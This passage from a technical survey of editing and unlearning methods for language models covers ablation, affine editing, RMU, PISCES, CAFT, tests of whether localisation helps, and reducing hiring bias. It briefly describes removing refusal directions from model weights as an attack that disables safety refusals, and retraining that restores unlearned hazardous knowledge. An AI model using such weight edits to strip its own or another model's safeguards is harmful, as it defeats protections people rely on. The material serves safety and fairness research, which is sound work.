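$$a' = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} a(x_n)$$

When Marks and colleagues tested their grammar circuits, they averaged each component's activation separately at each position in the sentence, because a component that is usually active on the subject may be inactive on the next word. The choice of texts to average over also matters, because an average over biographies of nurses would insert a female-associated value on every input.

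Both methods suit a component with only one function. If a head has other functions, these methods remove them too, whereas an edit along a direction is narrower.

### Moving an activation along a direction

Suppose gender varies along a direction $u$ of length one. Projection removes an activation's position along $u$, as in the subtraction used earlier to take gender out of the stream. Affine editing moves the activation to a chosen position $b$ instead. One formula covers both:

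$$h' = h - (u \cdot h - b)\,u$$

Setting $b = 0$ gives projection. For affine editing, the usual target is the midpoint between two groups. If $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the groups' average activations, then

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(u \cdot r_+ + u \cdot r_-)$$

An invented screening model with two numbers per activation shows why it matters where an edit moves an activation. The first number, $g$, is the position along the gender direction, and the second, $e$, measures relevant experience. Men average 2 on $g$ and women average 4. Every applicant in the training data is within 1 of their group's average, so $g$ always lies between 1 and 5. Projection moves a woman's activation from (4.2, 1.5) to (0, 1.5), outside that range, while affine editing moves it to (3, 1.5).

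Both edits preserve her experience, and both give her the same activation as a man with equal experience. But no applicant in training had a position of 0, while 3 is within the usual range. Suppose a neuron in a later layer computes $\max(0,\; g + e - 2)$. For applicants at their group's average, its output is:

| | Man, experience 0.5 | Woman, experience 0.5 | Man, experience 1.5 | Woman, experience 1.5 |
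|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Moved to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moved to 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Zeroing the neuron closes the gender gap by turning it off for everyone, so the model also loses the difference in experience. Using the midpoint closes the gap and keeps that difference. If the groups were unequal in size, the overall average would be a worse target than the midpoint. With nine men for every woman, the average would be 2.2, close to a typical man's position.

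Real models can break in a similar way. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that zeroing the race and gender directions worked in Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They suspect that Gemma-3's unusually large activations caused this. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), which introduced affine concept editing, describes a model that produced incoherent text after projection but stayed coherent after an affine edit. *MidSteer* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. Projection is the smallest change that removes a concept's linear trace if activations average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. The screening example doesn't meet the first condition, because the average position along the gender direction was 3.

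### Fitting the direction

To find $u$ and $b$, Karvonen and Marks ran each model on synthetic texts that differed in race or gender. At each layer they averaged the activations for each group, subtracted one average from the other, and divided every coordinate of the difference by its standard deviation. They scaled the result to length one and computed the midpoint between the two groups. When the model ran on real CVs, they applied the edits for both race and gender at every token and every layer. In their hiring tests, these edits brought the gaps in interview rates below 2.5 percentage points.

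Dividing by the standard deviation stops a few coordinates with very large values from dominating the direction, and it reduced the damage to Gemma-3's general knowledge. However, the edit may not make the groups' averages equal. Suppose the averages differ by (4, 1) and the standard deviations are (4, 0.5). The division gives (1, 2), which points in a different direction from (4, 1). After the edit, the averages still differ by (2.8, −1.4), and a classifier could use this difference to tell the groups apart. Karvonen and Marks wanted to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions, not to erase every trace of them.

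An engineer who does need to erase the linear trace can use the formula from *LEACE* (2023):

$$h' = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{-1/2}\,(h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the average, rescales the activations so they vary equally in all directions, keeps only the part along the difference between the groups ($P$), and undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from $h$ gives both groups the same average in every coordinate. Among affine edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least.

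The formula requires labels for the concept only during fitting. According to Karvonen and Marks, such labels are often missing for text generators, because they would have to cover individual tokens. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that for a concept with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction, and that a linear score can still be informative when the two groups have equal averages. For example, the score could rank members of one group above members of the other more often than chance.

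### Clamping a feature

If the search has produced a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, the engineer can clamp it, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value $c$:

$$h' = h + (c - f_i)\,v_i$$

As before, $f_i$ is the feature's activation and $v_i$ is its direction. Marks and colleagues set $c = 0$ to switch off 55 features in their occupation classifier. A negative $c$ pushes the activation below zero, which can suppress a topic more strongly.

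An affine edit changes the activations at every token, including tokens in texts unrelated to gender. Clamping a feature to zero changes nothing where the feature is already inactive, so it suits a narrow topic. Clamping it to a negative value would alter every token unless the engineer did so only where the feature was active. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) uses this conditional clamping to suppress hazardous biology knowledge.

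Clamping requires an SAE for the layer and somebody to judge what its features mean. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) also points to evidence that clamping makes text less coherent, and to the computation needed to run such large SAEs. For one of the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, computing all the features takes about 17 million multiplications per token, while the whole model has 70 million weights. An engineer can avoid most of this computation by computing only the clamped features, if the SAE calculates each feature independently.

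### Deleting neurons and directions from the weights

The output of an MLP is a sum over its neurons, where $a_i$ is a neuron's activation and $v_i$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the stream:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

To prune neuron $k$, the engineer sets $v_k$ to zero in the weights. This has the same effect as zeroing the neuron's activation on every run. If its average contribution matters, the engineer can add that average back as a constant.

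Pruning suits a neuron that has a single function. Gur-Arieh and colleagues consider it too coarse for removing whole concepts, which seldom correspond to single neurons. The effects of pruning may also not last. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which models quickly relearned deleted concepts using other neurons with similar meanings.

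A direction can also be deleted permanently. Every head and MLP writes to the stream through a matrix of weights, $W$, and the engineer replaces each of these matrices with

$$W' = (I - uu^{\top})\,W$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The term $uu^{\top}W$ is the part of the matrix that writes along $u$. With the same change to the token embeddings, nothing in the model can write along $u$, and every activation in the stream has position zero on it. The result is the same as projection at every layer, with no extra cost when the model runs.

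Proud and Fram used this edit as an attack. They took five models trained to refuse certain questions and removed up to three directions that carried the refusals. Refusal rates fell from at least 98.6% to at most 3.1%.

Affine editing is harder to build into existing weights. Karvonen and Marks used a different direction and midpoint at each layer, but whatever a matrix writes to the residual stream reaches all later layers, so changing the matrix to suit one layer would also change the input to the layers after it. A developer could ship the affine step as an extra operation in each layer, but people who download the model could delete it.

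### Editing part of a neuron with PISCES

Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed PISCES (Precise In-parameter Suppression for Concept EraSure) to remove one concept from a neuron's vector and keep the others. Each MLP output is a sum of neuron vectors, so they can apply an SAE trained on MLP outputs to the vectors themselves and see which features each one contains.

To find the features for a concept such as Harry Potter, they multiply each feature's direction by the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores. The result shows which tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. They keep features whose top or bottom tokens are mostly about the concept, then check the list by hand. The search relies on each feature's effect on the output, so it needs no labelled examples.

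They edit only neurons that contain a chosen feature strongly enough. If $m_f^i$ is the strength of feature $f$ in neuron $i$ and $\hat m_f$ is its highest strength in any neuron, the rule is:

$$\text{if } m_f^i \ge \tau\,\hat m_f, \quad\text{set } m_f^i \text{ to } -\mu\,\hat m_f$$

The engineer chooses the threshold $\tau$ and the strength of the edit, $\mu$. Suppose the highest strength is 10, $\tau$ is 0.4 and $\mu$ is 0.5. Neurons with strengths of 10 and 6 both go to −5, while a neuron with a strength of 2 stays at 2. The SAE then turns the altered features back into a vector, which replaces the original in the weights.

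The threshold matters because the SAE reconstructs each vector imperfectly, and small errors across many neurons add up. Gemma 2 2B tended to lose more general knowledge when disabling a concept required more features. The method worked best for concepts with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and worse for uranium, which had none. The method does not change attention heads, although they may store some knowledge.

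For one concept in Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES took about a tenth of the computation of RMU, the standard unlearning method. For ten concepts it took about a hundredth, because most of the computation goes into a feature search that the engineer can reuse. These figures exclude the computation needed to train the SAEs. In a later comparison on eight concepts, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) found the two methods about equally good at stopping models from answering open-ended questions. Accuracy after PISCES was 6.5% on a Gemma model and 5.3% on a Llama model, compared with 8.2% and 4.8% after RMU.

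### RMU, the baseline without localisation

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains a model to produce meaningless activations on unwanted material. Nobody has to find a circuit first. The engineer supplies a forget set of texts on the unwanted subject and a retain set of ordinary texts, then chooses a layer $\ell$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}} \lVert h_\ell(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}} \lVert h_\ell(x) - h_\ell^{0}(x) \rVert^2$$

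In the first term, $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ of the model being trained, $u$ is a random unit vector, and $c$ sets the length of the target $c\,u$. The term is smallest when every token of every forget text has the activation $c\,u$, which leaves later layers with no information about the text. In the second term, $h_\ell^{0}(x)$ is the activation of the original model, so any change in activations on ordinary text adds to the loss. A larger $\alpha$ keeps those activations closer to the original but weakens forgetting.

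Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split the forget term into two parts. If $\bar h$ is the average activation over $m$ tokens of forget text, then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \lVert h_j - c\,u \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar h - c\,u \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert^2$$

The first part moves the average to the target, and the second removes the differences between tokens. For two activations at (1, 3) and (3, 1) and a target of (10, 0), the first part is 68 and the second is 2. Shkabrii and colleagues give the example of a text about a father who is a florist and a mother who is a game developer. If all activations reach the target, later layers receive the same input for both parents, so the model has to give the same answer about each.

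The random vector has to stay the same throughout training. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested this on a related method. With a fixed vector, accuracy on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, which is close to chance. Accuracy fell only to 53.1% when the vector changed at each step, because the updates pointed in different directions and cancelled out.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced RMU, first used a direction computed by subtracting the model's activation on "You are an expert at" a hazardous subject from its activation on "You are a novice at" the same subject. This version lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its score on the general knowledge test MMLU from 58.5% to 57.0%. RMU uses a random direction instead, so even the target no longer depends on how the model represents the subject.

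They also found that they could compute the loss at one layer and update only that layer and the two before it. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) computed the loss at layer 7 and updated layers 5 to 7 to remove some MMLU subjects, weighting the retain term eight times as heavily as the forget term. Choosing layers limits where the edit can go, but it doesn't identify the components behind the knowledge. In November 2026, Shkabrii and colleagues still described RMU as one of the most widely used unlearning methods, so a method that starts by locating components should at least do better than RMU.

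### Confining the training to fewer layers or weights

An engineer who knows roughly where a capability lies can train only those layers to disable it. Proud and Fram compared different choices of layers in Qwen3-8B, which has 36, by trying to remove its ability to program in Perl. When they trained the MLPs in all 36 layers in one closely monitored run, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 46% to 11% in six training steps. Such a sudden drop makes it hard to stop training after the skill has gone but before other skills suffer. When they trained only layer 6, the decline was gradual, and all five runs reached the removal target without exceeding the limits on damage to other skills. When they trained 3 to 36 layers, at most two runs in five did.

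However, the single-layer edits were fragile. Each of the five models regained at least half of its lost performance after retraining on eight examples. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of layers, because the edits differed in placement and effective strength too.

Sondej and colleagues restricted the training further by updating only the first matrix in each MLP, which determines how active its neurons are. They argue that this makes relearning harder, because retraining can't update the weights of a neuron that has stopped responding. They also changed a weight only when doing so would worsen performance on the forget set and improve it on the retain set. This second rule made the largest difference in their tests, on models with up to about a billion parameters.

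*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers another explanation for fragile edits. It argues that RMU mostly changes activations along the directions in which they vary most, and that retraining easily reverses such changes. The paper's variant of RMU instead changes activations along directions in which they vary less.

### Removing a direction during training

The edits so far work on a model that already has the unwanted behaviour. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to prevent a model from learning such behaviour during fine-tuning. The developer first finds directions for the unwanted concept, for example with an SAE. During training, each pass replaces $h$ with the projected activation $h'$. Moving $h$ along $u$ leaves $h'$ unchanged, so the gradient in that direction is zero and training does not push the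 model to use it. Suppose a company fine-tunes a screening model on past decisions that correlate with both gender and qualifications. With the gender direction projected out, the model can reduce its errors only by using other information, such as qualifications. After training, the developer removes the projection and uses the model normally.

This differs from the retraining by Marks and colleagues, who kept the features off when they used the classifier. It also requires less planning than training that confines a capability to removable parts from the start.

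Casademunt and colleagues tested CAFT on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models, with 32 and 24 billion parameters. The paper also notes that CAFT requires SAEs and a person to interpret features for each model, and that nobody had tested it on the wider range of models the paper studied.

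CAFT suits a developer who is about to fine-tune a model and can predict what it should not learn. It isn't designed to remove a bias the model already has, and such a bias could return once the developer removes the projection. Run-time edits are applied after training, so, as *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) points out, steering a finished model with SAE features doesn't prevent fine-tuning from producing a misaligned model.

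A related method, *BLOCK-EM* (2026), penalises chosen SAE features during fine-tuning instead of removing them. To choose the features, the researchers fine-tune a copy of the model without the penalty and record which features change. They then test which of those can cause or repair the misalignment. Finally, they fine-tune the original model with the penalty on the chosen features.

### Which edit suits which model

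The table covers the resources needed to apply each edit, excluding those needed to find the components. The last column shows whether the edit still works when other people have the weights and can retrain them.

| Method | Reversible or permanent | Cost at each use | Data needed for the edit | When others have the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Reversible | Almost none | None | They can leave it out |
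| Mean ablation | Reversible | Almost none | Unlabelled texts | They can leave it out |
| Projection or affine editing | Reversible | Small, at each edited layer | Texts labelled by group | They can leave it out |
| Clamping an SAE feature | Reversible | Small to large, depending on the SAE | No labels, but an SAE and a person to read features | They can leave it out |
| Pruning neurons | Permanent | None | None | Other neurons can take over after retraining |
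| Projection in the weights | Permanent | None | Texts labelled by group | Retraining may restore the behaviour |
| PISCES | Permanent | None | No labels, but an SAE and a person to read features | Retraining restores part of the knowledge |
| RMU | Permanent | None | Forget and retain texts | Brief retraining can restore much of the ability |
| CAFT | Permanent | None | Fine-tuning data and directions to remove | Later training has no protection |

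The entries for PISCES and RMU are based on a test in which Gur-Arieh and colleagues retrained edited models on texts about the erased concept, without the answers to the test questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the concept returned to 65% of its original level after PISCES and 93% after RMU. It is unclear whether PISCES did better because it found the right features, since Proud and Fram saw similar resistance to retraining after some edits to random features.

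For a hospital or employer that runs its own copy of a model, affine editing is a sensible first choice against a demographic bias. It takes little compute, and the engineer can correct the direction or midpoint if problems appear. A developer who publishes a model with hazardous knowledge can't rely on a run-time edit, because anyone who wants the knowledge will leave the edit out. The developer has to change the weights, but none of the permanent methods in the table reliably withstands retraining.

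## Checking whether locating first improves the edit

Most of the edits described so far start with a search for the components behind a behaviour. This search takes time and computing power, and it is worthwhile only if the components it finds are also the best ones to edit. Many researchers have assumed that they are. Some have also treated a successful edit as evidence that the edited components were behind the behaviour.

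The assumption can fail even when the search finds the right layer. Suppose a model completes "Paris is located in" with "France" because the MLP in layer 5 adds 4 points to the score of "France", and no other layer stores the fact. An engineer who wants the model to answer "Sweden" could rewrite layer 5. But every layer adds to the same residual stream, so the engineer could also train layer 12 to add 6 points to "Sweden" whenever Paris comes up. Both edits change the answer, although layer 12 had nothing to do with the fact before.

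The two edits may still differ in other ways. After the edit to layer 12, the layers between 5 and 12 still receive the information that Paris is in France, and the model might use it to answer a question about the city's currency. The edit to layer 5 might do more harm elsewhere if the same neurons help with facts about other cities. The best place to edit therefore depends on whether the engineer most wants to change one answer, remove the information, or protect other abilities.

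### Rewriting facts in other layers

The first strong evidence against the assumption came from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They studied causal tracing, a form of activation patching that earlier researchers had used to choose which layers to edit. It starts with a normal run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In a second run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which hides the subject from the model. A third run keeps the noise but restores the original MLP outputs for one token in a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

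$$T = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

In this example, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers brought it back to 0.5 (an invented figure), their tracing effect would be 0.54.

The researchers traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They then used ROME, which changes one weight matrix in a single MLP, to replace each fact with a false one, and repeated this in nine layers. On a scale where 100% means the model became certain of the new answer, the edits averaged 99% in layer 6 and more than 96% in every other layer tested except the last. Yet tracing had placed many of the facts far from layer 6, for example in layers 16 to 20. Facts with a stronger tracing effect in layer 6 were slightly harder to rewrite there (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers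 tracing effect and edit success were almost unrelated.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. These figures may understate the value of tracing, because nearly every edit outside the last layer succeeded, which left little variance to explain. The researchers partly addressed this problem by testing four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact without replacing it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much more to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The tracing effect was most strongly related to edit success in an artificial task where the edited model had to answer correctly despite the noise.

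Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing shows where a model carries information during a run, but they consider where to intervene a different question. They suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what several others have added. Their evidence comes from short English prompts about simple facts, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with a behaviour, truthfulness. They worked with Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had picked the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each head's output. This edit worked much better on the chosen heads than on 16 random ones.

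However, the vectors came from the same activations used to choose the heads, so a head that ranked low in the search probably also got a poor vector. When Wang and Veitch instead trained the best edit they could for each set of heads, the random sets often did as well as the chosen one, and about as well as training without restricting the edit to particular heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were each enough on their own. A random-site control, in which researchers apply the same edit to randomly chosen components, is therefore fair only if they tune the edit as carefully at the random sites as at the located ones.

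Making a model more truthful is also different from removing an ability. Any head that writes to the residual stream might learn to push the model towards truthful answers, but it may not be able to remove knowledge that other components supply.

### Unlearning when the location is known

Edits at located sites could also work poorly because the search found the wrong sites. To address this possibility, researchers in an experiment presented at the language technology conference EMNLP in 2025 chose in advance where a model would store the knowledge.

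The researchers used 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They first trained each model on 90% of the questions, updating all its weights. Next, they picked 10% of the MLP neurons at random and taught the model the remaining questions by changing only the vectors that these neurons add to the residual stream. They then made the model unlearn those questions by changing the vectors of either the same neurons or a different random 10%.

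Unlearning usually damages more of the model's other knowledge as it goes on. The researchers therefore plotted retention against forgetting over the whole process and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means the model keeps more of its other knowledge for the same amount of forgetting. The table shows averages over five runs. WGA lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, NPO and DPO treat them as examples of bad answers, and RMU scrambles the model's activations on them.

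| Unlearning method | Llama, correct neurons | Llama, other neurons | OLMo, correct neurons | OLMo, other neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Knowing the correct neurons made no clear difference. All the p-values were above 0.3, and the other neurons did slightly better in half of the comparisons. The result was the same when the researchers compared forgetting once each model's general usefulness had dropped to 95% of its starting value. They also tried three existing localisation methods on models without planted knowledge. Choosing neurons at random gave a larger area than any of the three methods. In the Llama model, the area was 0.529 for random choice and between 0.491 and 0.525 for the three methods.

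Five runs are too few to rule out a small advantage for the correct neurons. The knowledge was also in an unusually well-defined place, whereas ordinary training updates every weight. The experiment covered only MLPs, and it measured forgetting and retention but not how easily someone could restore the knowledge.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) cite the EMNLP experiment and also look at recovery. They planted personal details of invented people in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and, when training on each group's details, changed only that group's random 5% of the eligible weights. They then checked whether existing unlearning methods changed the weights holding the unwanted details more than other weights. A score of 1 means a method separated the two sets of weights perfectly, and 0.5 is chance. For email addresses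 in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515.

The researchers also tested an edit restricted to the correct weights, which scored 0.915. The edit removed the email addresses about as well as SimNPO, the strongest existing method, and did less harm to the model's general abilities. Fewer addresses came back than with SimNPO when the researchers retrained the model on other people's details. But for numerical details such as phone numbers, the edit resisted recovery no better than SimNPO.

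Editing the right location may therefore make knowledge harder to recover, even if it doesn't improve the initial trade-off between forgetting and retention. But the restricted edit also used a different training objective from the methods it outperformed. To isolate the effect of location, researchers would need to compare the restricted edit with one that applies the same objective to randomly chosen weights.

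### Editing where the model looks a fact up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) responded to the evidence against localisation by arguing that its value depends on what researchers try to locate. They divide fact recall into two stages. When a model reads an athlete's name, MLPs in fairly early layers look up facts about the athlete, such as the sport, and add them to the residual stream. Later heads and MLPs extract the requested fact and turn it into an answer.

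Causal tracing and attribution both score components by their effect on the output. Guo and colleagues argue that this favours the extraction stage. An edit there can stop the model from stating the fact in one format but leave it in the residual stream, where the model could still use it to answer in another format. They propose editing the lookup stage instead.

To find this stage, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. Accuracy rose quickly between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8, depending on the model, so they edited the MLPs in those layers. Classifiers don't suit facts with many possible answers, so for these they first found the components that write the answer directly to the output, then the MLPs that supply those components with information.

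In one experiment, the researchers trained models to forget which athletes play basketball while still remembering every other athlete's sport. They trained only the chosen components, and kept the number of weights equal whether the components were chosen by lookup, causal tracing, attribution or at random. The table shows how often the edited models still gave the correct sport for basketball players, and how the models scored on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

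| Components trained | Original question format (%) | Multiple choice (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Attribution | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

In the attribution row, the edit seemed to have removed the knowledge completely, but the model still chose the right sport 76.7% of the time when it saw four options, so the format matters. Editing the lookup stage avoided this problem. Training the whole model also largely avoided it, and lowered the MMLU score by only 1.8 points more than the lookup edit did. Most of the lookup edit's advantage over causal tracing and attribution is therefore available without localising.

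The row for random components is hard to interpret because the edit barely worked even in the original format. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the lookup, causal tracing and whole-model edits, but reused the causal tracing settings for random components. Tuning the settings for random components as well might have given a stronger control.

In another experiment, the researchers taught the models false sports for 16 or 64 athletes. The edits worked about equally well in the original format whichever components the researchers trained. On multiple-choice questions, editing the lookup stage raised accuracy on the new answers by more than 40% compared with editing other components. The researchers then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal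 tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup stage.

In the paper's appendix, training the whole model or random components was competitive with the lookup edit in this recovery test. The experiments therefore give strong evidence that causal tracing is a poor way to choose what to edit, but weaker evidence that targeting the lookup stage makes knowledge harder to recover than editing without localisation. The evidence for targeting the lookup stage is stronger on multiple-choice questions, especially with a more varied set of facts, where the lookup edit beat every alternative.

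These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who mainly measured whether an edit changed the answer to the original prompt. Edits at many locations can change that answer, but removal also has to hold when the question is asked in other formats.

### Four newer tests

Proud and Fram tested four ways of locating a fact before deleting it, in models with 67 million to about 2 billion parameters. None clearly beat editing the model without locating the fact first.

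Two of the tests used parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into a sum of simpler pieces, in the hope that each piece does one job and can be deleted separately. Goodfire developed the first method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Proud and Fram applied it to a 67-million-parameter model and added a training objective that rewarded pieces whose removal would suppress one fact and leave other behaviour unchanged. They tried six settings on 34 facts about geography and the wider world. Weak edits left the facts in place, and stronger ones damaged neighbouring facts or ordinary text prediction. The method sometimes picked out the same pieces for different facts. Since it failed even on the facts used to train it, they did not test it on new ones.

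The other method, targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), did somewhat better. It split up MLPs in ten layers of Qwen3-1.7B to delete facts about film directors. The located pieces were more specific to these facts than random pieces, clearly in one run and slightly in another. But the edit lowered accuracy from 0.90 by only 0.20 to 0.24 before it began to damage neighbouring film facts. RMU, which needs no localisation, lowered accuracy by about 0.70. Proud and Fram did not check RMU for damage after a drop that large, so some of its larger effect may have come with more damage to other facts.

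They also didn't test whether retraining could undo the tPD edit. Their attacks had restored less than half of the accuracy that RMU removed. If the same attacks had failed against tPD, it would have been unclear whether the edit was robust or the attacks were too weak.

The third test used PISCES, which edits selected features inside neuron vectors, to remove knowledge of Harry Potter and the Republic of Ireland from Gemma 2 2B. Retraining restored the knowledge in most of the comparable models edited with RMU, but no PISCES model reached the researchers' threshold for recovery. This is not clear evidence that localisation helped, because several models given the same edit on randomly chosen features also stayed below the threshold, even though that edit had removed less of the knowledge to begin with.

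One explanation is that a PISCES edit makes a model harder to retrain whichever part of the model it changes. The edited models could still learn, scoring 5 out of 8 when tested on learning invented facts, compared with 6 for the original model. But Proud and Fram consider the test inconclusive because the set of random controls was incomplete and the damage from those controls did not fully match the damage from the located edits.

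In the last test, they reset 140 token embeddings (the lists of numbers that a model starts from) for names connected with 27 facts in a 67-million-parameter model, and recall of the facts fell to 0.06. Copying in embeddings from similar models, adjusted to fit, raised recall to between 0.77 and 0.82. Deeper layers may still have held the facts and needed only embeddings that identified the names, but the copied embeddings also carry facts of their own. They raised recall from 0.03 to 0.60 in a reference model built without the relevant names, so the test couldn't show how much of the knowledge the reset had removed. The method also requires a separate token for each name, and only 1 of the 307 tokens that the researchers checked in Qwen3 qualified.

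### Comparing edits at equal damage

To find out whether localisation helps, an engineer needs to compare the localised edit with two others. An edit made without localisation shows whether the search improves on a simpler method, and the same edit applied to randomly chosen components shows whether the choice of components matters. The engineer should compare all the edits at equal collateral damage, because a stronger edit usually removes more of the target but also does more harm.

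Suppose a model scores 70% on questions about a hazardous subject, and the engineer will accept a loss of 2 points on general tests. The figures are invented:

| Components edited | Target score, same edit strength (%) | General loss, same edit strength (points) | Target score at a general loss of 2 points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located | 35 | 4 | 48 |
| Random, same number | 58 | 1 | 49 |
| All | 30 | 9 | 57 |

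Editing the located components works about as well as editing random ones when each edit causes a loss of 2 points. The located components seem far better when both edits have the same strength, but editing them also causes more damage at that strength. Both choices do better than editing everything, so the benefit came from editing fewer components, and locating them first added almost nothing.

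Matching only the number of components would have missed this. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) matched located and random modules by number and found that editing the located ones removed more hazardous knowledge, although the gap shrank as they edited more modules. Their comparison doesn't show whether the advantage would remain if both edits did equal damage.

The retraining experiment by Chintam and colleagues, described earlier, made a better-matched comparison because retraining the ten heads linked to gender bias did as much damage as retraining ten random ones. Retraining the linked heads gave a better result on one bias test, which is evidence that locating them first helped, at least for that measure in GPT-2 small.

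The engineer first sets the damage limit and chooses the tests that measure the damage. For each choice of components, they tune the edit separately and adjust its strength until the damage reaches the limit. One random set isn't enough for comparison, because it may include important components by luck. With 19 random sets, a located set with no real advantage would beat all of them about 1 time in 20.

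The engineer then uses several question formats to compare how much of the target remains, and tries to restore the target by retraining. The retraining attack should be able to undo the edit made without localisation. If the located edit doesn't beat both alternatives, the engineer can skip the search and use the simpler edit.

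## Removing demographic bias in hiring, occupational and clinical tasks

In early tests on short scenarios and plain CVs, instructing the model to ignore race and gender removed almost all the measured bias. Editing the model is worthwhile only where such an instruction fails or has worse side effects than the edit.

### CV screening with realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks found that anti-bias instructions fail in CV screening when the prompt resembles one an employer might write. They changed the names on 111 real CVs from the information technology sector to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. They tested four open models (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B and Gemma-3 27B) and three commercial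 models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

When the prompt contained little besides the CV and the instruction, the open models invited Black and White applicants to interview at almost the same rate. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral's interview rates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. Across models and prompts, gaps reached 12 points, and they always favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The praise for diversity on Meta's page doesn't seem to explain the direction, because the commercial models showed similar gaps after the researchers deleted those phrases.

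Other changes to the prompt made the bias disappear and return. When the prompt included details about Meta, the commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered yes or no immediately. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer who tests one prompt therefore can't assume the result holds for a slightly different one.

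Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the written explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but found no mention of race or gender. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning in those cases never referred to the applicant's race or gender.

Affine editing along the race and gender directions worked with every prompt tested on the open models. The remaining gaps were usually under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. A gap of 2.4 points would still mean 24 extra invitations for every 1,000 applicants from the favoured group.

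The researchers had found the directions using short synthetic texts, so the edit also carried over to a different kind of document. It even worked on CVs that had no identifying names but listed membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a predominantly White one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, and the race edit removed most of the difference. The edit would probably not have removed a preference based on the colleges' prestige or location, because its direction was fitted to race.

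The cost in general knowledge, measured by accuracy on the MMLU test, depended on the model:

| Model | Before the edit (%) | After the edit (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
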